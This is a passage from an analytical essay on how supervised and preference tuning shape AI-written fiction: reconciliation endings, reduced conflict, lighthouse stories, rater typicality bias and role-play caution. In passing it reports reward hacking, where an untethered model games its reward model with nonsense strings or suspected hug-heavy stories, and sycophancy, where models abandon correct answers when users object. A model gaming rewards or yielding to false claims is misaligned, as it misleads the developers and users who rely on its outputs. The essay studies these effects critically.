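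They found the same tendency in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these, so the bias may not be confined to human raters. But these four comparisons didn't control for correctness, and a correct answer may be more predictable than a wrong one. Matching on correctness isn't a complete control either, because a clear, well-organised answer is probably both more helpful and more predictable than a rambling one with the same facts, and raters who preferred it would be showing good judgement rather than bias.

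A larger difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 500-token story, a weight of 0.57 on the average is the same as a weight of about 0.001 on the total. At β = 0.1, this would make γ about 1.01, which is almost no sharpening. So the published estimate supports the existence of a typicality bias much better than it supports an exponent of 6. The effect could still be that strong if raters respond to how familiar the plot is as well as how predictable the wording is, but measuring that would require pairs of stories that differ only in how common their endings are.

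Typicality bias alone can only increase the lead of endings that were already the most common. It might therefore explain why forgiveness went from frequent to nearly universal, but it poorly explains the surplus of female engineers that Thaler and colleagues found after preference tuning, since the pretraining text mostly associates such jobs with men.

### What happens to the minority

A 60% preference for reconciliation can mean that every rater chooses it six times out of ten, or that 60% of raters always choose it and the other 40% never do. The developers pool the votes without recording who cast them, so both cases produce the same reward model. In the second case, at β = 0.1, the 40% who want a parting would get one in fewer than 2% of stories.

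Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little time, but poorer students miss information they may need to afford college.

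In fiction too, a vote records which story a rater chose but not how strongly they preferred it. Most readers might find a reconciliation only slightly more pleasant than a parting, while a reader who has cut off contact with a violent father may badly want a story in which the daughter is right not to forgive him. If the developers could add up how much each ending mattered to each person, the parting might score higher, even with fewer votes.

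Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove how the pooling works when there are more than two options. With plenty of data and every pair equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks answers by their average rate of winning against the alternatives. This is the same ranking as in the Borda count, an old voting rule. It tends to favour compromises, as an invented group of raters can show:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
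|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Reconciliation | Uneasy truce | Parting |
| 40% | Parting | Uneasy truce | Reconciliation |
| 15% | Uneasy truce | Parting | Reconciliation |

The truce beats reconciliation in 55% of comparisons and parting in 60%, an average of 57.5%. Parting averages 47.5% and reconciliation 45%. The truce therefore gets the highest reward, even though 85% of the raters prefer a different ending, and a low β could make it the usual one. Pooling votes this way would help explain why conflict in model stories stays low, but only if raters of fiction are split into groups that each prefer a stronger ending the other dislikes. Votes linked to individual raters would settle this, but the pooled data don't include those links.

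### Smiling policemen and wedding parties

One of the earliest experiments in tuning a language model on human preferences was about the mood of fiction. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-2 continue short excerpts from books by about a sentence. Labelers saw four continuations at a time and chose the most "positive and happy" one. After the researchers trained the model on 5,000 of these choices, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

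In one excerpt, Pearl and her companions walk up to the counter at a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In the original GPT-2's continuations, they introduce themselves or ask for an officer, or the constable asks whether he can help. In all three published continuations by the tuned model, a policeman smiles. One turns to them with a smile, another stands up, "obviously pleased to see them", and the last waves them in with twinkling eyes.

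The cause is unusually clear here because the researchers told the labelers to pick the happiest continuation. But two labelers made the same choice only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices, and even the researchers agreed with one another only about 62% of the time. A model can evidently learn to be consistently cheerful even when the people labeling its training data often disagree about which continuation is happiest.

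The researchers adjusted the penalty's weight, β, during training to hold the KL divergence near 10. A model would diverge about that much if it produced only one in every 22,000 of the continuations it might have written before, so it could still change a great deal despite the penalty.

A programming error then showed how much a minor clause in the instructions could matter. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was happy. One night, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labelers liked least. It also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. By the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. This unwanted result came from reversing a preference the researchers really held.

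Another OpenAI model from the same period went wrong without any such error. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher at the time and a co-author of the GPT-2 experiment, later described a model that the company had accidentally trained too hard for positive sentiment. Its stories all led to a wedding party, whatever the opening. Usually the plot got there smoothly, but at least once the model ended the story, put in a section break and started a new one about a wedding.

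This is an anecdote with no published count of the weddings, and all the openings came from a fiction dataset. The weddings probably became common because the reward model measured happiness crudely and scored them above other happy events. Under the formula, if 1% of the reference model's stories ended with a wedding, and the reward model scored those one point above everything else, tuning at β = 0.1 would raise their share to 99.6%. A one-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, which is ordinary for a happy ending.

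The wedding parties came from a value, since someone had decided that the text should be positive. But there is no sign that anyone decided marriage was the best thing that could happen to a character. A critic who read only the stories might well have accused OpenAI of promoting marriage. That critic would have been right that training caused the pattern but wrong about the value behind it.

### Where real training departs from the formula

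The formula describes the best possible solution, which a training run may never reach. Ziegler and colleagues checked this in a side experiment with a smaller model, replacing the human labelers with an automatic classifier of product reviews so that the true reward was known. After 2 million continuations, as many as in their main experiments, the model was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. A real model also can't adjust each story's probability separately, because it uses the same weights for every prompt and story. Training on bedtime stories may therefore change how it ends a war novel.

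Developers may also deliberately stop training before the model reaches the optimum. This limits the concentration, but the amount of training then matters in much the same way as β. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows exponentially under idealised training without a penalty. If some amount of training multiplies the odds of reconciliation by 1.5, ten times that amount multiplies them by 58, the same factor as a penalty with β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues add that stopping early can reduce the reference model's bias but not remove it, because training still moves the model toward a biased target.

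The values of β in the worked example aren't directly comparable with those in published experiments. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 when they trained models to summarise text, but they first rescaled the rewards to have a variance of 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a published β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. The example therefore shows that a 60% preference *can* produce a 98% habit, but it doesn't measure how far training has shifted any particular model.

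The reference model's probabilities for individual texts are also far less even than the 50% in the example suggests. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. The researchers suspect that differences in length are the cause, because every additional word lowers a text's total probability. The votes may therefore have little effect on which of two particular stories a model writes, even if they strongly affect how often its stories end in a certain way.

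The reward model's errors are harder to correct for than any of this. The reward model learns from votes on stories that the reference model wrote, but tuning pushes the language model towards stories unlike those, where the scores are less reliable. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty altogether, the language model earned its reward with strings of words such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Such nonsense is easy to notice, but a model that exploited a reward model's tendency to overrate hugs would produce readable stories, and its developers might take the hugs for a success.

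Labelers' votes can also differ from what the developers wanted. In the summarising experiments, the tuned models learned to copy whole sentences from the original, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Nobody had told the labelers to reward copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying was the easiest way for a model to be accurate, and that it also let labelers work quickly, since copied sentences are quick to check. Labelers even preferred these summaries to ones that people had written. A rater with forty stories to read might similarly favour a reconciliation, because it is quicker to recognise as an ending than one that leaves open whether two people will meet again.

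## Which stage of training, and which data, the habits come from

The formula for a tuned model can't show whether a real model already favored an ending before preference tuning. To find out, researchers need versions of the same model saved at each stage of training, which commercial developers rarely release. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Olmo, whose saved versions and training data are public.

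### Conflict, stage by stage

In the most detailed study of fiction, Li and colleagues had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue human stories. They used 3,023 stories from the *New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers produced in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and each version wrote five continuations from each point. They compared each continuation with the author's own text from that point on.

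A classifier then gave every sentence one of 28 emotion labels. "Conflict" here means only that the label was anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust. A calmly narrated massacre would score low on conflict, and a squabble over the washing-up would score high. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
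| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

Conflict falls by 39 percentage points between the base model and the final one. SFT accounts for 36 of those points, DPO for about two, and RLVR for less than one. If post-training gave this model a preference against conflict, most of it seems to have come from the answers the model imitated during SFT, before any training that ranked answers. By contrast, DPO cuts surprise and curiosity roughly in half.

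Conflict falls most at the step where the prompt also changes, since only the later versions were instructed to continue the story. To test the instruction's effect, Li and colleagues gave it to the base model as plain text. On the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, compared with 36.5% for the SFT version, so the instruction explains about a quarter of the drop from the base model to the SFT version. Because the instruction raised surprise, it must have lowered conflict alone by more than ten points. It changed almost nothing on the other two sources.

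The base model's 47% is also suspect. Its *New Yorker* continuations average about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors, which suggests that many of them were rambling or broken. Li and colleagues sampled all the versions at a setting that makes unlikely words more probable than usual, and a base model may handle this less well than a tuned one. For the other two sources, the base model almost matched the human authors' level of conflict. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that it wrote too much conflict because web text contains too much emotionally charged writing, which should have affected all three sources.

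### Nearer to human authors, or farther away?

Li and colleagues argue that post-training overcorrects, leaving conflict, surprise and neutral narration all farther from the human level than they were in the base model. In their own *New Yorker* figures, only neutral narration ends up farther away, and by less than a point. Conflict goes from 26.7 points above the human level to 12.3 below it, and surprise goes from 11.5 above to 8.0 below. If the comparison used ratios instead of differences, the claim would hold for conflict and surprise but fail for neutral narration.

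A fairer summary would take all the emotions together. If $m_k$ is the share of a model's sentences in category *k*, and $h_k$ is the human share, then

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |m_k - h_k|$$

is the share of the model's sentences that would need a different label to match the human mix. With the leftover category included, *D* is about 38% for the base model, 12% for the SFT version, 20% after DPO and 21% after RLVR. By this measure the final model is much closer to the *New Yorker* authors than the base model was. But preference tuning did move it away from them, because the SFT version had been closer still.

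The overcorrection claim does hold for conflict in the other two sources. In the workshop stories, conflict made up 11.2% of the human sentences and 12.2% of the base model's, but only 5.9% of the final model's. On StoryStar, the figures were 9.9%, 9.7% and 5.2%. DPO caused the largest fall on StoryStar, while SFT caused the largest in the workshop stories, though the StoryStar figures come from only 100 stories.

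The final model also adapts much less to the story it is continuing. Human authors in the *New Yorker* wrote about twice as much conflict as those on StoryStar, but the final model's conflict figures are between 5% and 8% for all three sources. For conflict and surprise combined, the gap between the highest and lowest sources is 17.8 points for the human authors and 3.3 for the final model.

The overcorrection looks less general when other companies' models are included. Li and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Tuning lowered the combined share of conflict and surprise in every comparison, but on the *New Yorker* stories the three tuned models were within about two points of the human authors, and on the other two sources they were all still above the human level. Tuning seems to reduce conflict and surprise fairly generally, but only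 Olmo ended up far below human authors.

### Less anger, but no extra cheer

Training does not appear to have rewarded cheerfulness, which should have raised warmth well above the human level and reduced sadness. Warmth and sadness both rise between the odd base model and the SFT version, then change by only one or two points. In the final model's *New Yorker* continuations, warmth is slightly less common than in the human ones, while sadness and fear are slightly more common. Conflict and surprise fall far short of the human level. By contrast, the GPT-2 model that OpenAI tuned on labelers' choices of the happiest text wrote conspicuously cheerful text, with policemen who kept smiling.

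The final model's characters therefore suffer about as much as human authors' characters but get angry much less often. Anger usually has a target, whereas people can be sad or frightened without blaming anyone. This pattern fits the earlier finding that endings in AI fiction are settled rather than happy, and could reflect a value, such as a belief that people shouldn't fight.

The drop in conflict and surprise could also be a matter of style. Neutral sentences replaced most of what was lost, so the model may only have learned to narrate with restraint. A plain sentence about a slammed door may convey as much anger as a shouted insult, but a classifier is less likely to detect it. In a test on literary sentences, this classifier found only 52% of those labeled as conflict. Li and colleagues argue that such errors make the gap between human and model text look smaller than it is. That is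 true if the classifier misses the same fraction of conflict in both, but not if it misses more in the model's text because the quarrels there are more understated.

The same stages of training that lowered the conflict also made the prose more evenly paced, a change with no moral content. Li and colleagues measured how far the subject moves between one sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their average size. Human authors stay on a subject and then jump to another, so their jumps are uneven, and they scored 0.105 on the *New Yorker* stories. The base model scored 0.096, the SFT version 0.089, and the DPO and RLVR versions 0.081. The instruction in the prompt can't explain this decline, because it made the base model's jumps slightly more uneven.

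### Elias and the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports an even clearer case of a strong habit with no obvious value behind it. Hamilton and Mimno sent five minimal requests, such as "Write a story", to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo and three small commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered each request 1,000 times. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories and the word "keeper" in 48.1%. The name Elias appears in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

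At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. This figure is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the words for being common in these stories, and some, such as "baker" and "mayor", are ordinary. That caveat doesn't apply to "lighthouse", which occurs only 5.5 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 recent English-language novels. At that rate, at most about one in 280 stories of this length would contain the word.

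A default can be extremely strong without expressing a value, as the lighthouse shows. Models differ from human writers much more in how often they use lighthouses than in how often they use acceptance endings, which in StoryScope were less than twice as common in the models' stories as in the human ones, though the prompts were different. Yet the lighthouse story would work just as well in a windmill, and it's hard to imagine a rater who thought lighthouses were morally better, although a critic could read the lonely keeper as a tribute to patience or service.

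### Tracing the words through the data

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives their frequency per million words.

| Word | Recent novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data | The four models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
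| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The names plausibly come from post-training, where Elara is about 90 times as common as in the pretraining fiction. The lighthouse is harder to explain because it is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in the pretraining fiction, yet it appears in the models' own stories roughly 300 times as often as in the post-training ones. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would hardly ever write about a lighthouse.

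The share of stories with at least one of the 11 words rises through the stages of post-training, from 3.0% of the 68,674 SFT stories to 8.0% of the 6,876 in the preference data and 10.9% of the 3,408 in the reinforcement learning data. In their abstract, Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data as where these words occur. But they counted only the accepted answers in the preference pairs, so the counts don't show whether raters favored stories with these words. Training on the pairs could push the model strongly toward the words if only 2% of the rejected stories contain them, but would give it no particular push if 8.0% do. The rejected answers are public, so anyone could count the words in them, as Thaler and colleagues did for gendered words in an earlier Olmo's data.

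The problem with the 10.9% figure is different. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so a lighthouse in the dataset is normally part of a request or a reference answer, not a story that earned a reward. Filtering may also have raised the figure. Ettinger and colleagues found that a few characters dominated an intermediate set of chat data for this stage. Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, apparently from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, each appeared between 957 and 1,284 times. To balance the data, the researchers capped every character at ten appearances. Removing so much fan fiction would increase the proportion of Elias stories in what remained, even if nobody intended it.

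Hamilton and Mimno wonder whether training teaches models to prefer the "safest" stories. Much of the fiction in Olmo's post-training data is fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some of it is sexual. A model that learned to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content might fall back on the harmless stories that remained, such as those about lighthouses. The habit would then come from a real value that lighthouses don't themselves express, much as repeated weddings came from OpenAI's wish for positive text.

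This is a conjecture, and Olmo's preference data offer little support for it. Many of the pairs compare an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model, so they are meant to differ in ability, not safety. The conjecture would be more convincing if the rejected stories turned out to contain far more adult material or borrowed characters than the accepted ones. It might fit commercial models better, since their developers have more reason to worry about copyright, but their data aren't available to check.

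### A habit that no example contains

Preference tuning can strengthen a habit that doesn't appear in the preference data, so counting words in accepted answers may not reveal where the habit came from. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a case from outside fiction. It measures how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yet the researchers found no example of this behavior in the preference data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and in the 11 where a user corrected a fact, the model wasn't giving in to a false claim.

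The explanation lies in the pairs of strong and weak models. Suppose that model *C* writes every preferred answer and model *R* every rejected one. The reward that best explains such data is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models write answer *y*. DPO therefore rewards whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one, including things that nobody was trying to teach. In Olmo's case, the strong model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the weak one. When the researchers trained only on these pairs, the rate rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the weak model's answers became the preferred ones, it fell to 0.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between the two models mattered more than the preferred answers themselves.

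The same thing could happen with story endings. Suppose the strong model reconciles its characters in 40% of stories and the weak one in 20%. Among pairs where only one story ends in reconciliation, that story will be the preferred one 73% of the time. DPO would then give the model a clear preference for reconciliation, even though nobody had read or compared the endings.

Swapping the labels would be a good experiment for fiction too. If a model trained on the swapped pairs wrote characters who quarrelled more than those of a model trained on the original pairs, the low conflict would come from a difference between two Qwen models. Preference tuning would then have caused it without reflecting any person's judgment about conflict. The people who trained Qwen might still have made such a judgment, but researchers would have to look for it in Qwen's training data.

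### The dispute over SFT and RLHF

Researchers have argued since 2022 about which training method makes models repetitive. The argument started with Conjecture's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which mistakenly blamed RLHF for the narrow output of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, for instance, that model strongly favored 97. Other LessWrong contributors then tried text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and it didn't favor 97 in the same way. They saw no strong reason to think that RLHF narrows output more than fine-tuning on examples does.

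That rebuttal measured only how certain the models were about the next token. This is weak evidence about how varied their stories are, because a model can be quite unsure of every next word and still end each story with a wedding.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) examined 4,374 whole stories from three OpenAI models, which were prompted to write as authors of different genders, ethnicities, sexual orientations and levels of education. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was the most repetitive and kept using names such as Amara and Rachel whichever author it was asked to write as. Hamilton suspects too much alignment. But both older models varied more, and one of them had been through RLHF while the other had only had instruction tuning, so RLHF by itself is a poor explanation of the difference. The study also didn't include a base model, so it can't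 show how much variety had already been lost before any of these models existed.

Later experiments supported both sides. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite Kirk and colleagues (2024) for the finding that RLHF reduces variety, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. They also cite one study that traces the loss of variety in stories to DPO and another that traces the loss in reasoning to SFT. Their own experiment helps explain the disagreement. They compared two lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, Think and Instruct, which went through the same types of training with different data. For each prompt, they collected 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the gain or loss in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

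| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of Think's loss of variety, while DPO also had a large effect on Instruct. The most likely reason is the SFT data. Two models wrote all of Think's examples, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. By the time Think reached DPO, it had little variety left to lose. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so its 38% loss combines an earlier, steeper fall with a partial recovery. Still, the experiment shows that knowing which training methods were used isn't enough to predict the stage at which a model will lose variety.

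The two lines ended up almost equally narrow on stories. For the same Reddit prompt, 16 base-model stories were effectively 6.9 different ones, while 16 from either final model were effectively about 2.6. Think's vocabulary became more varied over the same period, so the tuned models were telling much the same story in different words. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, still chose the final models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. Karouzos and colleagues could separate the loss of wrong answers from a narrowing among the right ones on tasks with checkable answers, but that isn't possible for stories, which have no right answers.

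Their measure also doesn't show which stories disappeared. A model that dropped every unhappy ending could score the same as one that dropped every happy ending. So the dispute over SFT and RLHF is mostly about when variety is lost. To find where a value comes from, researchers also need to check which endings remain after each stage, as Li and colleagues did for emotions.

### Does the model's taste change too?

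A model that learned to prefer some kind of story in post-training might favor that kind when judging stories as well as when writing them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this for predictable writing, using successive versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family's models.

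The researchers measured how predictable a story was by the probability a language model gave to each successive token. When the other family's base model scored the stories, OLMo-2's became 9% less surprising per token after SFT and Zephyr's 25% less. DPO did not make them any more predictable by this measure. But when each family's own fully trained model scored the stories, they became more predictable after SFT and again after DPO, so preference tuning was still changing how the models wrote.

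For the judging, the researchers estimated how predictability affected each version's choices, using the equation

$$p_x = a + b\,\Delta s + c\,\Delta\ln \ell$$

Here $p_x$ is the probability that the judge picks story *x* over the other story, Δ*s* is how much more surprising *x* is, and Δln ℓ is the difference in the logarithms of their lengths. A negative *b* means that the judge favours predictable stories. When the judge was asked which story was better, *b* fell from −0.057 to −0.069 between OLMo-2's base and final versions, a change worth about half a percentage point on an average pair, while Zephyr's rose from +0.024 to +0.076. Although the writing had clearly changed, any change in taste was too small to detect. The shift towards predictable stories could have been somewhat larger than measured, up to about five percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

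DPO directly changes the probability that the model will write each answer, but it doesn't require the model to give matching verdicts when asked for an opinion. A habit in a model's fiction may therefore have no counterpart in its judgments, which makes the habit look less like a value. But the study is small, and predictability isn't a moral quality, so the same models might still have acquired a taste for forgiveness. Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so the researchers couldn't separate a preference for surprising stories from a preference for stories by more fully trained models.

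The judges' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. As a check, the judges chose between a story and the same words in random order. Every version passed when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained version failed. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, so a developer who used a small model like this to reward creativity could end up rewarding nonsense.

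Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried and failed to build pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. Some of the less predictable stories didn't make sense. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character wonders how it can be missing from the map. They rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and in six pairs they preferred the more predictable story. Eight pairs are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that some apparent typicality bias is only a preference for stories that make sense.

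## Whether the habits survive contrary instructions and appear outside fiction

A model that reconciles its characters when the prompt leaves the ending open may only be predicting what the reader wants. If so, one sentence of instruction should change the ending, because it states what the reader wants. A value should be harder to change by instruction. If a model softens a feud that the plot requires, or makes a ruthless character relent, a wrong prediction about the reader can't be the reason.

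Lack of skill could still explain the failures, so their direction matters as much as their number. A clumsy writer will make some villains too kind and some saints too harsh, whereas a writer who dislikes cruelty will go wrong mainly with the villains. Role-play is a convenient way to check this, since the model is told how each character should behave and has to follow those instructions many times.

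### Forty stories frozen in the middle

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty English short stories from 2026 magazines and twenty unpublished Chinese scripts for short dramas. The researchers first checked that no model in the study could identify the stories or continue them from memory. They then stopped each story between 56% and 70% of the way through and had a model write a persona card for every main character. Each card covers the character's traits, manner of speech, relationships, private knowledge, long-term motivation and current goal.

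In each replay, one model played all the main characters from the freeze point on. Six models did this for each story, making 240 replays in total: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, set the scenes, worked out the consequences of each action and played the minor characters, but nobody steered the plot. A replay ended when the central conflict or all the characters' goals were settled, when two rounds in a row brought no real change, or when it ran out of rounds.

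A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked out 3,846 decisions with consequences. The researchers ran each of these moments again with the persona removed. The sentence "You are a character in this story" replaced the character's traits, and the relationships and motivation disappeared. The name, the location, the memories of past events and the record of the replay so far all stayed. Without knowing which action was which, the judge then gave both of them one of five labels, ordered by how hard the character pushes:

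| Label | What the character does |
|---|---|
| Yield | backs down, complies under pressure, drops a claim |
| Hold | waits, watches, postpones acting |
| Press | pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking, proposing or negotiating |
| Oppose | openly refuses, accuses or makes demands |
| Cross | crosses a line by force, threat, theft, deception or rule-breaking |

The judge also read each card and the situation with the action hidden, and named the label that the card called for. It could add one neighboring label if the card clearly supported it. Call this set of one or two labels *I*, the label of the character's action *y*, and the label of the action without the persona *y*⁰. Then

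$$\text{adherence} = P(y \in I) \qquad\qquad \text{efficacy} = P(y \in I \text{ and } y^0 \neq y)$$

Adherence is how often a character acted as the card called for. Efficacy includes only those cases in which the model acted differently without the card.

In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job at Lady Isolde Varne's manor and want to be paid and leave. She orders her servant to keep the front door shut and put them in separate rooms. Caspar, played by GPT-5.5, refuses to be parted from Nell. His persona card puts solidarity with a companion above his own comfort, so the judge had already decided that only the label "oppose" would fit, and it gave his refusal that label. With the persona removed, he walks towards the foyer as ordered while looking for a way out, which the judge labeled "press". The decision counts towards adherence because the label matched the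 card, and towards efficacy because the label changed when the persona was removed.

That last label is debatable, since walking where you are told looks a lot like yielding. Changing it would not affect how this decision counts, but the labels are clearly rough. Three of the researchers also labeled a sample of the actions, and their agreement with each other was 0.51, where 0 is chance. The judge's agreement with their majority label was 0.71.

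### Is the model the cautious one?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed the characters five times during each replay and analyzed only the 2,824 decisions by characters whose answers still matched their cards. The characters mostly did what their cards called for, with adherence between 80% and 86% for all six models. They would apparently have done most of it anyway, since on about three choices in four the action without the persona already fell within what the card supported. Efficacy was only 7% for Gemini and 16% to 18% for the others.

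"Apparently" is needed because the researchers removed the card but not the history. By round 13 Caspar has spent twelve rounds behaving like Caspar, and a model that reads those rounds can work out what he is like. The researchers acknowledge this and show that, under two assumptions,

$$\text{efficacy} \;\le\; P(\text{the persona changed the action}) \;\le\; \text{adherence}$$

The lower limit holds because a card's earlier influence can go undetected in the history. The upper limit assumes that when a card changes an action, the new action is one the card supports. For GPT-5.5, the persona therefore changed between 17% and 86% of the choices, a range too wide to show whether the persona or the model contributed more.

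Without the persona, the model's action was weaker than the card called for in about one choice in six, and stronger in about one in ten. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the caution comes from the model, which limits how far a character will go. But their figures for characters who still had their personas are less one-sided. The last column here is 100% minus the two before it.

| Card calls for | Share of decisions | Followed | Weaker action | Stronger action |
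|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The researchers' evidence for a ceiling is the bottom row, where characters whose cards called for crossing a line failed to do so one time in five. But "cross" is the strongest label, so any failure there has to be a weaker action, just as any failure to yield, the weakest label, has to be a stronger one. Characters failed to yield more often than they failed to cross a line. With each row weighted by its share of decisions, characters acted more weakly than their cards called for about 7% of the time and more strongly about 10% of the time.

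Once the persona is in place, the failures tend towards the middle of the scale, where characters ask, propose and negotiate, rather than towards caution overall. Random labeling errors would produce some of this pattern, because "press" is by far the most common label. GPT-5.5 comes closest to having a real upper limit. It followed 64% of the calls to cross a line, compared with 79% to 87% for the other five models.

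Individual characters sometimes act more cautiously than their cards direct. Isolde's card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, she affirmed this in all five interviews, with a perfect trait score each time. But when her card called for force, she switched to something more cautious, and so did the model without her card. Across all the characters, interview scores barely predicted efficacy (correlations between −0.22 and +0.09), so asking a model what its character believes is a poor way to find out what it will have the character do.

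### Stalled instead of reconciled

Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories settled their central conflict. Of the other replays, 118 came to a standstill, 102 used up their rounds while the story was still moving, and 13 ended in some other way, such as with a failed goal. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and an engagement follows two years later. Under all six models, the replay ends without her accepting or refusing.

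The replays look different from the fiction that models write on their own, in which characters come to accept their situation and the plot ends tidily. Here, the human writers are the ones who reconcile people. The judge rated every story on seven-point scales at five moments. From the first to the last, the originals became 1.5 to 2 points brighter and warmer, while the replays moved by less than a point on every scale. By the end, relationships in the replayed Chinese scripts were 3.3 to 4.2 points colder than in the originals, most of which finish warmly, but the gap for the English stories was only 0.7 to 1.4 points. The models mostly didn't reconcile characters even though these scripts gave them every opportunity to, which suggests that they hadn't learned to value reconciliation for its own sake.

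Caution could explain both patterns if the difference lies in who controls the outcome. A model writing a story alone decides what everyone does and whether it works, so its heroine can call a meeting and the developer who wants to demolish the old buildings can turn out to be reasonable. In a replay, the model chooses only one character's next move at a time. The same model also plays the opponent, who is just as careful, so neither character will use force or give way.

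A preference for settling things by ordinary means, without coercion, fits better than "caution", since a cautious character should yield readily and these characters often failed to yield when their cards called for it. Such a preference would produce reconciliations when the author can make talking succeed and standstills when nobody can. It would also fit the drop in conflict in Olmo's stories after tuning. This is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't ask the same models to finish the same forty stories as authors. If a model reconciled the secretary with everyone when writing alone but left her undecided in the replay, its values could hardly explain the difference.

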